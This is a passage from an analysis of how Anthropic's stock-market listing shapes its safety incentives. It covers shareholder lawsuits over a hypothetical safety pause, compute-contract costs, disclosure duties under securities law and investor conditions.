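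The listing could also make employees more independent. An employee who has sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign in protest, which is much harder when all their wealth is in stock they can't sell. The danger is probably greatest while lock-ups prevent staff from selling most of their shares.

### Lawsuits after a costly pause

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a new model can help people build biological weapons, delays its release by six months, and the shares fall 20%, from $117 to about $94. The shares sold in the IPO would lose $26 billion in value, and law firms would almost certainly look for grounds to sue.

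Shareholders who sued over the pause would have to prove that Anthropic had misled them, for example by saying the model was on schedule when it already knew about the problem. Showing that the pause was expensive would not be enough, because Anthropic's legal form lets its directors put safety ahead of profit. Shareholders who sued over the prospectus would have no loss to claim with the shares at $94, above the offer price.

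The threat of lawsuits therefore gives Anthropic more reason to reveal a problem early than to avoid pausing. But a specific commitment, such as "we will stop training if this test fails", can support a lawsuit if the company breaks it, while courts usually dismiss vague statements about caring deeply for safety as mere advertising. As a result, lawyers may advise Anthropic to write looser policies. This worry is conjecture, but it will look more justified if the changes Anthropic is now considering to its scaling policy replace clear limits with general intentions.

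### Compute bills that don't stop during a pause

Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing even if it doesn't use it, so any long interruption is expensive. Mills noted that missing some payments could also put the company in default on other agreements and cut off its access to data centres. The contracts are well documented, but nobody has shown that they have affected a safety decision.

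Pausing would cost Anthropic far less if it delayed training a new model than if it withdrew its current ones. During a training delay, it could use the idle chips to serve customers instead of buying expensive short-term capacity, which is one reason the six-week delay may cost relatively little. But models less than six months old bring in more than 80% of revenue, or at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic withdrew them, many customers would switch to an older Claude model, but others would leave. The pressure not to pause is therefore strongest when a danger appears after a model is already on sale.

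The listing didn't create these bills, and in the short run it made them easier to pay. If Anthropic had stayed private, with the same contracts and $118 billion less in the bank, it would have found a pause harder to afford.

### What a listing does for disclosure

Amodei himself has said that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks because so much money and power are at stake, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Securities law gives them some incentive. The State of AI, an AI industry website, argued that warning about AI used to have no downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that the company can now be sued over what it leaves out of a prospectus.

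Courts have enforced this against technology companies. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data but did not disclose it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. The appeals court's decision gives a company like Anthropic a strong reason not to describe an accident as a mere possibility after it has happened.

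Anthropic's amendments are an example of this kind of disclosure. Within eight days, investors learned that the company might soon cross an important threshold and then that it had. Anthropic might have published this anyway, and California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. But the maximum penalty under that law is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size and far less than shareholders can claim.

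Legal liability still has two large gaps. It covers only information that matters to investors, so Anthropic might not have to report a near miss that alarmed researchers but cost the company nothing. It also punishes misleading statements rather than dangerous products. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million for misleading investors about the safety of its 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing had been listed for decades, but its disclosure duties did not prevent either crash.

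### Does public money make Anthropic more independent?

Before the IPO, Anthropic relied heavily on money from companies that also sell it computing power or compete with it. Such investors can attach conditions. Google's financing, for example, includes revenue targets, so Anthropic would be penalized for a pause that reduced sales. Investors who bought shares in the public offering set no such targets and have little voting power.

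The listing makes Anthropic freer to go against the wishes of any one financial backer, but it still depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for much of its computing and sales. It is unknown whether Anthropic will use its extra freedom for safety, since its cash could pay for either a long pause or a faster race.
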